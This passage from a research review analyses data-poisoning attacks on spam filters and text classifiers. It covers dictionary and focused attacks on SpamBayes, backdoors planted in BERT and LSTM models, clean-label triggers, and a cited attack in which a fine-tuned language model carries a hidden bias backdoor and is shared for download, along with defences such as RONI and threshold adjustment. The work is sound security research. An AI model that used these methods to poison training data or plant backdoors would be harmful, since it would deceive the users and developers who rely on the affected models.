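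Locking the data away did not mean avoiding public sources. Among respondents whose training data were inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but about 42% drew at least 1% of their data from public sources, and 10% drew more than three quarters. (This group must be smaller than the 194 people behind the 71.6%. If it were not, 47.1% of it would be 91 people, and only 82 in the whole sample used no public data. The percentages fit a group of 121, probably those who answered "not accessible at all" and not "under access control".)

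These figures put a ceiling on what an attacker could poison through public sources. They do not estimate how much an attacker would poison. Let q be the share of the training data that comes from public sources, and r the attacker's share of that public data. The budget of an attacker who has no other way in is

α = q × r.

The survey asked what share of training data comes from public sources. That share equals the attacker's budget only if the attacker wrote everything the victim took from those sources. If a company draws 10% of its data from the web and an attacker controls 1% of what the company collects there, the budget is 0.1%.

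*SpamDam* shows how much q can differ from the attacker's budget. All of its labelled data come from public sources, so its q is 100%. About 12% come from two collections that other researchers had already published, so an attacker can no longer add to them. The other 88% come from social-media posts, where 300 accounts posting at the average rate supply 0.5% of the messages. The attacker's budget is therefore about 0.4% of the whole set.

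Grosse and colleagues do not always distinguish between the share of training data that comes from public sources and the share an attacker can alter. They write that an attack altering 5% of the training data affects 40.6% of the cases in their sample, those that draw at least 5% of their data from public sources. But the attacker would have to write all of the public data used by a company at exactly 5%, and a tenth of it for a company at 50%. The share of systems that a 5% attack could reach is therefore lower than 40.6%, but how much lower cannot be determined from the survey.

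The ceiling may also be wrong for spam filters. An organisation that trains a filter on its own incoming mail could truthfully answer that none of its data come from public sources, even though any stranger can send it mail. The relevant ceiling is the share of mail that comes from strangers, which includes all of the spam and some of the ham. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the real exposure may be greater, because they asked only about routes that practitioners know of.

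The sample also calls for some caution. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6%, but that figure assumes a random sample, and they recruited volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America. They also found a weak correlation (−0.24) between the maturity of a company's AI projects and the share of its training data that came from public sources. This suggests that a sample with more beginners would look more exposed to poisoning.

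The answers are now more than three years old, and there is little newer evidence. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports a study of people working at different companies, but warns that it had too few participants to generalise to the industry. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, argues that organisations must now accept that "any large dataset may contain adversarial content", because large datasets depend on many scattered hosts, some of them short-lived. Someone who takes over a host can change its content, and developers who trust the source will download the new version. This is a good reason to expect some poison in web-scale data, but not a basis for choosing 1%, 5% or 10%.

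### The case for budgets above 10%

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend much larger budgets for models that learn from sensors and other connected devices. Only a few suppliers make this equipment, so many devices have the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who has broken into one device can break into others of the same kind with almost no extra effort. If 300 of a factory's 1,000 sensors are identical and every sensor supplies an equal share of the data, an attacker who exploits one flaw could control 30% of the training set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore tested budgets from 0% to 45%.

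Their attacker also has a reason to want that many. A few extreme data points can do great damage to a model, but they stand out, and a victim who spots them may throw away the whole training set. Many points with small changes can achieve the same effect with less risk. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attacker therefore uses a larger budget to avoid detection, while the outsider that Das and colleagues describe uses a smaller one for the same reason. Which is safer depends on what the victim checks. Many ordinary-looking points are more likely to get past a victim who looks for strange individual examples, but less likely to get past one who watches the volume from each source.

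Sensors are only the motivating scenario. The experiments used datasets on loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. In these experiments, poisoned points replace clean ones, although the paper's formula describes adding poisoned points to the clean data. Replacement suits the sensor scenario better, since a hijacked sensor sends false readings in place of true ones. It also takes fewer poisoned records to reach a high percentage. To reach the largest budget, 45%, on a dataset of 3,361 loans, an attacker would have to replace about 1,500 records or add about 2,750.

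Spammers share some of these advantages. The same software can open and run many fake accounts, so each additional account may cost little unless the platform limits what accounts can do. But spammers can only add messages, not replace other people's.

Das and colleagues consider an attacker with almost no limit on their budget. The attacker fine-tunes a language model, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller dataset, and plants a backdoor that biases its answers on some topic. They then offer the model for download on a sharing platform, and the victims are the people who use it. Because the attacker assembles the dataset, they can poison as much of it as they like, and Das and colleagues tested 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

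The extra poison helped some methods far more than others. Das and colleagues had another language model score how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. For questions about the company OpenAI, the score without a backdoor was 0.13. With plain fine-tuning it was 0.15 at 5% poison, 0.17 at 33%, 0.14 at 50% and 0.58 at 100%, so a tester who stopped at 5% would have missed this attack. A different method, which trained on biased answers written by the more capable GPT-4, already scored 0.51 at 5% and did no better at 100%.

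This attacker is relevant to many organisations. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no such models. A company in the first group could prevent outsiders from tampering with its own training data and still deploy a model that someone else had poisoned.

Neither argument carries over easily to an attacker who can only send spam. Someone who controls sensors or assembles the dataset can corrupt any part of it, including the examples that would counteract the poison. A spammer can't alter the ham class and must deliver every poisoned example through the victim's inbox.

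## How 1% of messages disabled a word-counting spam filter

A spammer can seriously damage a spam filter even if they can only send mail and all of it is labeled as spam. Nelson and colleagues added 101 emails to a training set of 10,000, and SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack exploits how the filter uses word counts to classify messages.

### From word counts to a verdict

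SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers. It counts the spam and ham messages in the training set, N_S and N_H, and for each word w the spam and ham messages that contain it, N_S(w) and N_H(w). The word's raw spam score is

P(w) = (N_S(w)/N_S) / (N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H).

A word's score equals its frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in ham. A word found only in ham scores 0, and a word found only in spam scores 1. Because the formula compares frequencies within each class, it treats spam and ham as equally likely beforehand, whatever their proportions in the training set. Poison makes the spam class larger, but that alone doesn't make SpamBayes more likely to classify a message as spam.

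A raw score means little if the filter has seen the word only once or twice. SpamBayes therefore pulls it towards a neutral value:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the neutral value, and s sets how strongly the formula pulls scores toward it. Nelson gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1, so a word seen once, in a spam message, scores 0.75 instead of 1. Without this smoothing, a word found only in ham would score 0, and because the filter multiplies scores together, a spammer could get an advert delivered by including one such word.

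To classify a new message, SpamBayes uses at most 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. Words missing from the message have no effect. The method for combining the scores comes from Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, who adapted an earlier proposal by Paul Graham. If the message has n usable words, the filter computes

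S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w)) and H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w))),

where χ²₂ₙ(y) is the chance that a chi-square random variable with 2n degrees of freedom is no larger than y. S is the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a smaller product than the n word scores. It is close to 1 when the words point to spam, and H is close to 1 when they point to ham. The message score is

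I = (1 + S − H) / 2.

(The 2008 paper swaps the letters S and H, but its message score is the same.) With the default thresholds, the filter labels a message ham if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Peters (2003) explained in *How low can you go?* that a message with strong evidence in both directions reliably scores near 0.5. Poisoning creates many such messages, because some words in a legitimate email still point to ham while others now point to spam.

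### What 101 messages do to a word's score

Suppose the clean training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. The attacker sends emails that each contain a long list of ordinary words, and the victim trains on them as spam. The raw scores of three words on the list change as follows:

| Word's occurrences in the clean set | No attack | 10 messages (0.1%) | 101 messages (1%) | 526 messages (5%) | 1,111 messages (10%) |
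| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ham, 0 spam | 0 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50 ham, 5 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 500 ham, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

The second and third words start with the same score, but at a 1% budget the second points to spam while the third still points clearly to ham, because the attacker has more clean evidence to outweigh for the third. For the rarest word, eight attack messages are enough to push the score above 0.6, where it starts to count as evidence of spam. The most common word needs 824, a budget of 7.6%.

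At a 1% budget, the attacker writes 101 of the 5,101 messages in the spam class, so every word on the list appears in at least 2% of that class. As a result, any word found in fewer than about 1.3% of ham messages (65 of the 5,000) becomes evidence of spam.

Scores change even more for words that were absent from the training data before the attack. These words start at the neutral score of 0.5, so SpamBayes ignores them. After 101 attack messages, their smoothed score is 0.995.

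Huang and colleagues explain that rare words matter so much because a typical message contains several of them. A word's frequency in email is roughly inversely proportional to its popularity rank, so a few words are very common and a great many are rare. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in a given future message, but an attacker who poisons thousands of them at once will affect most messages.

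The formulas also show how many poisoned words are needed to change a verdict. Suppose a legitimate email has 20 usable words, each either "rare" (found in 5 ham messages and no spam in the clean set) or "common" (found in 500 ham and 50 spam messages). Before the attack, the email's score is close to 0 whatever the mix of rare and common words.

| Words in the email | Score after 101 attack messages | Verdict |
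| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 common | 0.01 | Ham |
| 15 common, 5 rare | 0.34 | Unsure |
| 10 common, 10 rare | 0.92 | Spam |

### Choosing the words

The attacker wants to raise the expected spam score of the next legitimate email. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so for a given number of attack messages, adding a word to them doesn't change the scores of other words. The only drawback of extra words is that they make the messages longer. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word, while one who knows exactly which email to block needs only the words in that email. Nelson and colleagues derive both of their attacks from this reasoning. The dictionary attack approximates "every possible word" with a long word list, and the focused attack uses whatever the attacker can guess about one message.

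Nelson later found two exceptions to the rule that including more words strengthens the attack. One occurs when spam vastly outnumbers ham. Including a word that is rare in ham can then lower the word's score, because the filter has seen the word more often and gives more weight to its raw score, which is still low. With the default settings, this requires more than seven times as much spam as ham for a single attack message, and over 300 times as much for 101 messages. The other occurs because SpamBayes ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so a word that moves into or out of that range can shift the message's score the wrong way for the attacker. Neither matters much in practice, and the first did not arise in any of his experiments.

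### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues drew their messages from a public collection that combines the mail of the energy company Enron with added spam, assembled for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The main training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the sample into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

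They compared an English dictionary from the spelling checker Aspell with the most frequent words in a collection of posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They also simulated an attack containing every possible token, which no one could actually send. The thesis adds a shorter Usenet list and gives these results for a 1% budget:

| Word list | Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified |
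| --- | --- | --- |
| Aspell dictionary | 98,568 | 18% |
| Usenet, short list | 25,000 | 19% |
| Usenet, long list | 90,000 | 37% |
| Every possible token | Not feasible | 96% |

The rates appear to count "unsure" verdicts as errors. The 2008 paper, which used attack messages with empty headers, gives 36% for the long Usenet list. In the thesis, each attack message carried the header of a real spam message, which made almost no difference.

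The choice of words mattered more than their number. The short Usenet list did as much damage as a dictionary four times its length, because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in email. About 16,100 of the Aspell words occur in the TREC collection, compared with 26,600 from the long Usenet list. Even the long Usenet list leaves out many of the names, numbers and other odd strings in real mail, which probably explains most of the gap between 37% and 96%.

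Nelson also ran the attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again half spam and with a 1% budget, and reported each verdict separately:

| Attack | Ham kept as ham | Ham marked "unsure" | Ham marked as spam | Spam marked as spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

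With either real word list, more of the lost ham was labeled "unsure" than "spam". Users could miss the "unsure" messages if their email program puts them in a separate folder instead of the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider "unsure" nearly as bad as "spam" for a legitimate email, because a filter is of little use if the user still has to search through a folder of doubtful mail.

The poisoned filter also caught more spam. In a mailbox that is half spam, the Aspell attack lowered the share of messages classified correctly only from about 88% to 82%. An administrator tracking overall accuracy might overlook the problem, and one tracking only the spam catch rate would see an improvement.

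The filter lost 34% of the ham to the Aspell attack here, compared with 18% in the main experiment. This may be because a smaller training set leaves more words unseen or rarely seen, but Nelson found little difference between sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages. The 2,000-message set was 75% spam, which should have weakened the attack slightly, because the same 1% is then a smaller share of the spam class.

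Calling the filter "unusable" at 1% is also a judgement. Nelson and colleagues argue that most users would gain nothing from a filter that loses this much mail, but they did not test how users react. The abstract of *Misleading Learners*, the 2009 version of the work, describes the budget as 1% of the *spam* training messages. That would be about 50 emails, but the experiments used 101.

The free filter BogoFilter, the email program Thunderbird and the learning part of SpamAssassin all used the same basic algorithm, so the attack should also work on them. SpamAssassin combined its learned score with hand-written rules, which would reduce the effect. A neural filter doesn't keep a separate count for each word, so it wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way.

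### One percent of the messages, three quarters of the words

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge how much text their attack adds. At a 2% budget, the 204 attack emails contain 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set if they carry the long Usenet list, and 7 times as many if they carry the Aspell dictionary. The short Usenet list adds 1.8 times the original text, according to the thesis.

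These ratios imply that an ordinary message in the collection has just under 290 tokens, so a 90,000-token attack message is more than 300 times as long. At the 1% budget in the main result, the attacker wrote about three quarters of the tokens in the training set.

The threat model has a loophole here, because the budget limits how many messages the attacker can send but not how long they can be, and SpamBayes gives every word full weight however long the message is. If the attacker had to spread the short Usenet list over emails of normal length, getting each word into 101 of them would take about 8,800 emails, or 47% of the training set. Each word would still be less effective, because the extra messages would enlarge the spam class and reduce the share of spam containing that word.

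A defender could refuse to train on very long messages. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) similarly suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the TREC collection have more than 5,000 tokens. With a 5,000-token cap, an attacker would need about 505 emails to put each word of the short Usenet list into 101 messages, and about 1,800 for the long list. Those are budgets of 4.8% and 15%, so this simple rule means the attacker needs at least five times as many emails.

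Nelson doubts such a cap would be enough. The TREC collection had lost many of its attachments, so real mail may contain more long messages than the collection does, in which case a cap would discard useful training data. An attacker can also choose a shorter, better word list. Both objections are fair, but a cap would still rule out the exact attack that produced the 36% figure.

Message length may also help explain why earlier tests of word stuffing looked less alarming. Graham-Cumming reviewed them in *Virus Bulletin* in 2006 and concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". Several of these tests measured evasion rather than poisoning. In his own 2004 test, adding random words got only 0.04% of the modified spam through. Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes that year by adding 100 random words or 50 common English ones, though critics objected that their test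 emails had unusually sparse headers. Neither test had the filter learn from messages of anything like 90,000 words.

The closest forerunner was a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, in which common words in the training spam made a filter block more legitimate email. They proposed ignoring common words, or moving their scores towards 0.5, because an attacker can easily guess them. Against a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, this would protect the wrong words, since the attack shifts the scores of rare words more easily than those of common ones.

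Mason, a co-author of that experiment, noted the similarity when the 2008 paper appeared. He added that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the intervening four years.

### Blocking one particular email

The emails in the focused attack contain words that the attacker expects in a particular legitimate email, such as the names of a rival company, its products and its staff. Nelson notes that these attack emails are about the same size as ordinary mail, so 1% of the messages is also roughly 1% of the text. The focused attack therefore shows more clearly than the dictionary attack that a small budget can do harm.

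In the 2008 experiments, the clean inbox held 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker tried to block 20 randomly chosen ham emails, one at a time. Nelson and colleagues varied two things:

- **Share of words guessed.** With 300 attack emails, a budget of 5.7%, and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the verdict changed for 60% of the targets.
- **Number of messages.** With a 50% chance of guessing each word, 100 attack emails, a budget of 2%, blocked the target or made it "unsure" 32% of the time.

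Guessing only some of the words can work because the attack raises the guessed words' scores a lot and lowers the other words' scores only slightly.

Nelson repeated the experiment for his thesis with 10,000 messages, and the attack was far stronger. When the attacker knew half the words, a 1% budget was enough to change how the filter classified more than 90% of targets. Nelson had also changed the method so that the attacker knew a fixed share of each email's words, instead of having an independent chance of knowing each word, and he had excluded targets with 100 tokens or fewer.

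The first change can't explain much of the difference. In a 100-word email, an attacker who guesses each word with a probability of one half will guess between 40 and 60 of them about 96% of the time, which is close to always guessing half. So either short emails made up much of the 2008 sample and were hard to block, or something else differed between the experiments. The thesis results are safest to apply to longer emails.

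The thesis also reports results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where a 1% budget is only about ten attack emails:

| Share of the target's words known | Target reaches the inbox as ham | Marked "unsure" | Marked as spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who knows a third of the words in a target email can usually get it marked only as "unsure". To send it to the spam folder reliably, the attacker must know nearly all of its words, which is realistic if the email follows a template, as the paper suggests competing bids might.

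### Rejecting harmful messages

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures each new message's effect on the filter before adding it to the training set. In the 2008 version, the defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from existing mail, trains one filter with the suspect message and one without it, and counts how many more test messages the first filter gets wrong. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the message if the average increase in errors is large.

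This works because the training set is tiny. One attack email added to 20 messages is nearly 5% of the total, while one among 10,000 has little measurable effect. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while the worst of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A threshold between those values caught every attack message and no ordinary spam.

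For the thesis, Nelson used training samples of 100 messages and based the threshold on how much the filter's accuracy varies when it learns from an ordinary message. RONI again rejected every dictionary message, but it also rejected 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without an attack, these rejections lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 97% to 95% and raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. Nelson suggests that some ordinary spam happens to resemble an attack and confuses the filter.

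RONI did much worse against focused attacks. It rejected 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words. When the attacker knew all of them, it rejected 25%, and 21% of the targets reached the inbox, compared with none without the defence. The defender tests each message against mail that has already arrived, but a focused attack harms a future email that may look nothing like the test messages.

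Training several filters for every incoming message is also slow. If a new kind of spam looks more like ham than like earlier spam, RONI may reject correctly labelled examples of it, so the filter takes longer to learn to recognize it.

### Moving the thresholds

The second defence leaves the poison in the training set and adjusts the cut-offs for the verdicts. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so ham may still score lower than spam even when both have moved up. The defender trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half, and computes for each possible threshold t

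g(t) = N_S,<(t) / (N_S,<(t) + N_H,>(t)),

where N_S,<(t) is the number of spam messages that score below t and N_H,>(t) is the number of ham messages that score above it. As t rises, more spam falls below it and less ham remains above it, so g climbs from 0 to 1. The defender puts the ham cut-off where g is 0.05 and the spam cut-off where g is 0.95. Nelson and colleagues also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower "unsure" range.

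With these thresholds, the filter never marked ham as spam at any budget tested, up to 10%, and it marked only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it also marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages. The user would no longer lose legitimate mail to the spam folder but would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand.

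## What the same budgets do to neural text classifiers

The dictionary attack exploits SpamBayes's word counts, so its success at a 1% budget may not carry over to a neural classifier. *SpamDam* tested two kinds of attack on a neural spam filter. With 1% poison, an indiscriminate attack hardly changed how many legitimate messages the filter blocked, but a backdoor made it block as many as 54% of the harmless messages that contained a chosen brand name. The first result is weaker evidence than it appears, and the backdoor experiment lacked some controls.

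### The filter and its attacker

The filter is a version of BERT, a language model that researchers often fine-tune to classify text. This version was pretrained on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages. *SpamDam* fine-tuned it on 80% of the labelled messages, roughly 63,700 spam and 6,200 ham, and kept the rest for testing. The filter reads at most 80 tokens of each message, so an attacker who controls 1% of the messages can't supply three quarters of the text, as happened with SpamBayes.

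The attacker posts false spam reports on social media. As before, the poisoning rates are shares of the spam messages only. If the spam total includes the attacker's messages, a 1% rate means about 640 messages, or 0.9% of the training set.

### Reporting harmless messages as spam

In the indiscriminate attack, the attacker reports ordinary tweets as spam. *SpamDam* picked tweets at random and kept only those the unpoisoned filter classified as non-spam. The results show recall (the share of spam caught) and the false positive rate (the share of non-spam blocked).

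| Attacker's share of the spam | Share of the whole training set (α) | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 99.53% | 7.49% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 98.11% | 7.99% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 97.93% | 6.84% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 97.54% | 6.70% |
| 45% | 43% | 97.86% | 6.34% |
| 50% | 48% | 99.74% | 25.77% |
| 60% | 58% | 99.83% | 33.91% |

At budgets up to 45%, the attack barely affected legitimate messages. The number flagged as spam rose or fell by fewer than 20, out of about 1,540 in the test set. The false positive rate then quadrupled between 45% and 50%. *SpamDam* concludes that indiscriminate poisoning has only a minor effect at practical budgets.

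The small loss of recall is odd because false spam reports should make a filter more likely to label messages as spam. Yet at 1% poisoning, the filter missed 1.89% of spam, up from 0.47%. Raising the rate from 1% to 45% made little further difference. If the poison caused the drop, more of it should have caused a larger one, so part of the drop may just be variation between training runs. The table gives only one figure for each rate, so there is no way to check. The sudden jump at 50% could have a similar cause, since recall rose at the same time, as if the whole filter had shifted towards "spam". Another filter might shift at a very different budget.

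### Why the reassuring result is weak

Before poisoning, the filter already blocked about one in 13 legitimate messages, and 70.79% of those in the balanced test set, which were mostly tweets. An attack could have raised the second figure by at most about 29 points. A filter trained on so few legitimate messages is poorly suited to testing whether an attack causes more of them to be blocked.

The choice of test data also hides damage. The poison consisted of tweets, but the legitimate messages used to test the poisoned filters were text messages from two older collections. A filter could have learned to label anything resembling a tweet as spam without lowering its score on this test. By contrast, the dictionary attack on SpamBayes targeted the words that people use in the emails it was tested on.

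The filter's precision is even less informative. It stayed above 99% at every rate up to 45%, but a filter that flagged every message in this test set would score 91%.

A change of dataset can also cause false positives, without any poison. A BERT filter that Tang and Li fine-tuned on the Enron emails blocked 79.92% of the legitimate messages in the SMS Spam Collection, more than twice the highest false positive rate that *SpamDam* got from poisoning.

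A better experiment would attack a filter that works well before poisoning. *SpamDam* trained such a filter on balanced data, but used the original, mostly-spam training data for the indiscriminate attack.

The attacker was also weak, because random tweets are about the least harmful poison that someone with this much access could submit. More carefully chosen poison can do more damage. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They changed the labels of the training reviews that most influenced the model. Its accuracy fell substantially, and fell further as they changed more labels. A spammer can't edit the labels of existing examples as this attacker can, but the experiment shows that fine-tuned language models are not generally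 immune to indiscriminate poisoning.

So the evidence supports only the claim that random harmless tweets, reported as spam in realistic numbers, don't make this filter block many more ordinary text messages. It doesn't show how a good neural spam filter would behave if 1% of its training data were well-chosen poison.

### Planting a brand name

The second attack is a backdoor whose trigger is the name of a well-known company. It makes the filter block legitimate messages, such as those from a bank. *SpamDam* calls it a "reverse backdoor" because a spammer's backdoor would normally help spam get through. As with SpamBayes, the target class is spam and the harmed class is ham. The purpose is close to that of the focused attack, but the attacker needs to guess only one word.

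*SpamDam* inserted a brand name into harmless tweets, reported some of them as spam, and kept another 1,000 for testing. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the filter flagged as many as 54% of the test tweets, while its overall accuracy fell by 1.58 percentage points. At poisoning rates above 15%, the filter tended to flag all of the test tweets.

A small budget can achieve this because the clean data contains few counterexamples. The training set has only about 6,200 legitimate messages, and a given brand name probably appears in few of them, while the attacker adds about 640 spam-labelled messages that all contain it. The same imbalance made rare words the easiest to poison in SpamBayes.

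The accuracy figure is weaker evidence of stealth. The indiscriminate attack at 1% lowered accuracy by 1.39 points, nearly as much, even though it had no hidden purpose. An administrator would have trouble spotting either attack.

A human reviewer might reject harmless tweets labeled "spam". In a third experiment, the attacker instead adds the brand name to messages that really are spam. Every label is then correct, so a reviewer who checks only whether each message is spam will approve them all. This clean-label attack also respects the one-class limit, so it is the closest match to the threat model of the SpamBayes experiments. *SpamDam* reports a high success rate at 5% poison or less. At 10%, it reports an accuracy loss of 1.65 points, compared with 2.13 points for harmless tweets.

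Real spam already contains many brand names, because phishing messages pose as banks and delivery firms. This makes the attack easy to hide, but it also makes the experiments harder to interpret, because an unpoisoned filter may have learned from ordinary phishing to associate a bank's name with spam.

Two comparisons would show how much of the success comes from the planted trigger:

- **The clean filter on tweets with the brand name.** This would measure how suspicious the name looked before the attack.
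- **The poisoned filter on the same tweets without the name.** This would reveal whether the filter had learned to distrust the brand or just tweets in general.

*SpamDam* reports neither. The test tweets behind the 54% result had passed the clean filter before anyone added the brand name, so something in the experiment changed the verdict on about half of them. The real-spam variant provides weaker evidence because it used 1,000 randomly selected tweets, and the paper doesn't mention removing those that the clean filter would have flagged anyway. The balanced test suggests that this filter flags roughly three quarters of ordinary tweets. If the test tweets were unscreened, a 75% success rate would be possible without any poison.

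### Backdoors when the rest of the model works

Studies of film reviews avoid this problem because the poisoned and test texts are of the same kind. If the model still classifies ordinary reviews correctly but misclassifies them once the trigger is added, the trigger must be responsible.

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained an LSTM on 10,000 IMDB film reviews, half of them positive. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. The poison was negative reviews, each with an innocuous extra sentence and a false "positive" label. The success rate is the share of 300 negative test reviews that the model classified as positive once they contained the sentence, averaged over five runs.

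| Poisoned reviews | Budget | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.5% | 58% | 73% | 78% |
| 100 | 1% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| 200 | 2% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 500 | 5% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews never fell below 83.5%, compared with 84.5% for the clean model. This is much better evidence than the spam filter result that an attacker can plant a backdoor with a 1% budget, although the task is different and this attacker can assign false labels.

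Backdoors also have an advantage over indiscriminate attacks outside text. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared false labels with backdoors at the same rates, from 5% to 20%, on small images of digits and clothing. False labels visibly reduced ordinary accuracy. The backdoors worked on at least 96.7% of the test images and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 3.3 points.

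### The price of a correct label

An attacker can plant a backdoor with fewer poisoned examples if their labels are false. When a negative review containing the trigger is labeled "positive", only the trigger accounts for the label, so the model learns to rely on it. If the review is actually positive, its praise already accounts for the label, and training on it does little to make the model rely on the trigger.

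Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, compared attacks on BERT using false labels and correct labels. With false labels, fewer than 300 poisoned examples gave a 100% success rate on each of three tasks. With correct labels, the attack needed almost 3,000 on SST-2, a collection of short film-review extracts. Relative to about 60,600 clean training examples, those budgets are 0.5% and 4.7%.

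One of the three tasks was spam detection on the Enron emails, with "not spam" as the target class. Here the clean-label attack needed more than 10,000 poisoned emails, far beyond a 10% budget for a collection of about 33,000. Poisoning at that scale skews the labels toward one class, which is more noticeable than the backdoor. It also cut the filter's accuracy from 99.4% to 52.5%, a drop Gupta and Krishna attribute to the label imbalance.

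They then cut the budget to as little as a fifth by rewording the poisoned examples so that a model would misread them but a person would still label them correctly. This again made the trigger the most useful clue to the label. On the Enron emails, this version had an almost perfect success rate and left accuracy at 99.3%. A clean-label attack on a spam filter can therefore work on a small budget, but the attacker needs a reasonable stand-in for the victim's model and, to plant this particular backdoor, messages that the victim will record as ham.

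Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, left the labels unchanged and chose more carefully which examples to alter. Their attacker also trains a stand-in model, then puts the trigger into the examples that this model rates least typical of their own label. At a budget of 2%, the average success rate over 48 combinations of model, data and trigger was 68%, compared with 42% for examples chosen at random.

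Part of that gap may come from failed training. Six of the 48 random-choice runs scored exactly zero, and their accuracy figures suggest that the model gave every text the same label. Without those six combinations, careful selection averages 68% and random choice 48%, a gap of about 20 points instead of 26.

Kirci and Gursoy also varied the budget from 0.5% to 10%, using careful selection and a trigger that consists of a writing style instead of particular words. The results depended heavily on the data:

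- **IMDB reviews.** The attack was close to complete success at 1% to 2%, so a larger budget had almost nothing left to add.
- **SST-2 and HateSpeech**, a collection of online comments. Success kept rising with the budget, but the gains shrank past 5%. On HateSpeech it went from zero at 0.5% to only about 60% at 10%.

Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed near 90% throughout.

The IMDB reviews average 234 words, while the texts in the other two collections average fewer than 20. A style is easier to detect in a long review, which may be why the attack worked so much better on IMDB. The IMDB training set is also about three times as large, so the same poisoning percentage means about three times as many poisoned texts. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a text message gives an attacker less space than a film review, and the IMDB curve is not a sound basis for predicting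 results on SMS spam.

Even with the same data and the same 2% budget, an attack's success can depend on the victim's model. An attack that planted rare words in carefully chosen IMDB reviews succeeded 94% of the time against BERT but only 5% of the time against RoBERTa.

### Less poison or a stronger trigger

In the film-review results, longer triggers worked better when there were few poisoned examples. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a theory of this trade-off. Its "budget curve" shows the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen success rate for each fraction of poisoned data. A stronger trigger is easier for the model to learn but also easier for a person to see, so a defender can use the curve to work out how visible an attack of a given size has to be.

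The paper models each class as a cloud of points with a bell-shaped spread. The attacker takes a fraction f of one class, moves those points a distance t in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The direction is the trigger and t is its strength. (The paper writes π for f and α for t, but those letters already have other meanings here.) When the two classes are the same size, the budget is f/2 of all the data.

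For a linear classifier, which simply adds up weighted features, the poison tilts the weights by an amount proportional to f × t. A test point with the trigger has also moved by t, so the total push towards the wrong class is proportional to f × t². Keeping that push constant gives

t ∝ f^(−1/2).

An attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong.

A neural network can also learn new features from its data. Seddik and Seddik represent this with a single neuron that can respond to the square of a feature. The poison teaches the neuron to detect the trigger, with a sensitivity proportional to f × t². The neuron then squares the trigger in the test point as well, so the push is proportional to f × t⁴, and

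t ∝ f^(−1/4).

With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker now needs a trigger only 3.2 times as strong. The table applies the formulas for small amounts of poison to a case where the clean model is 93% accurate and the attacker wants a 90% success rate. It gives trigger strength in standard deviations of the clean data within a class.

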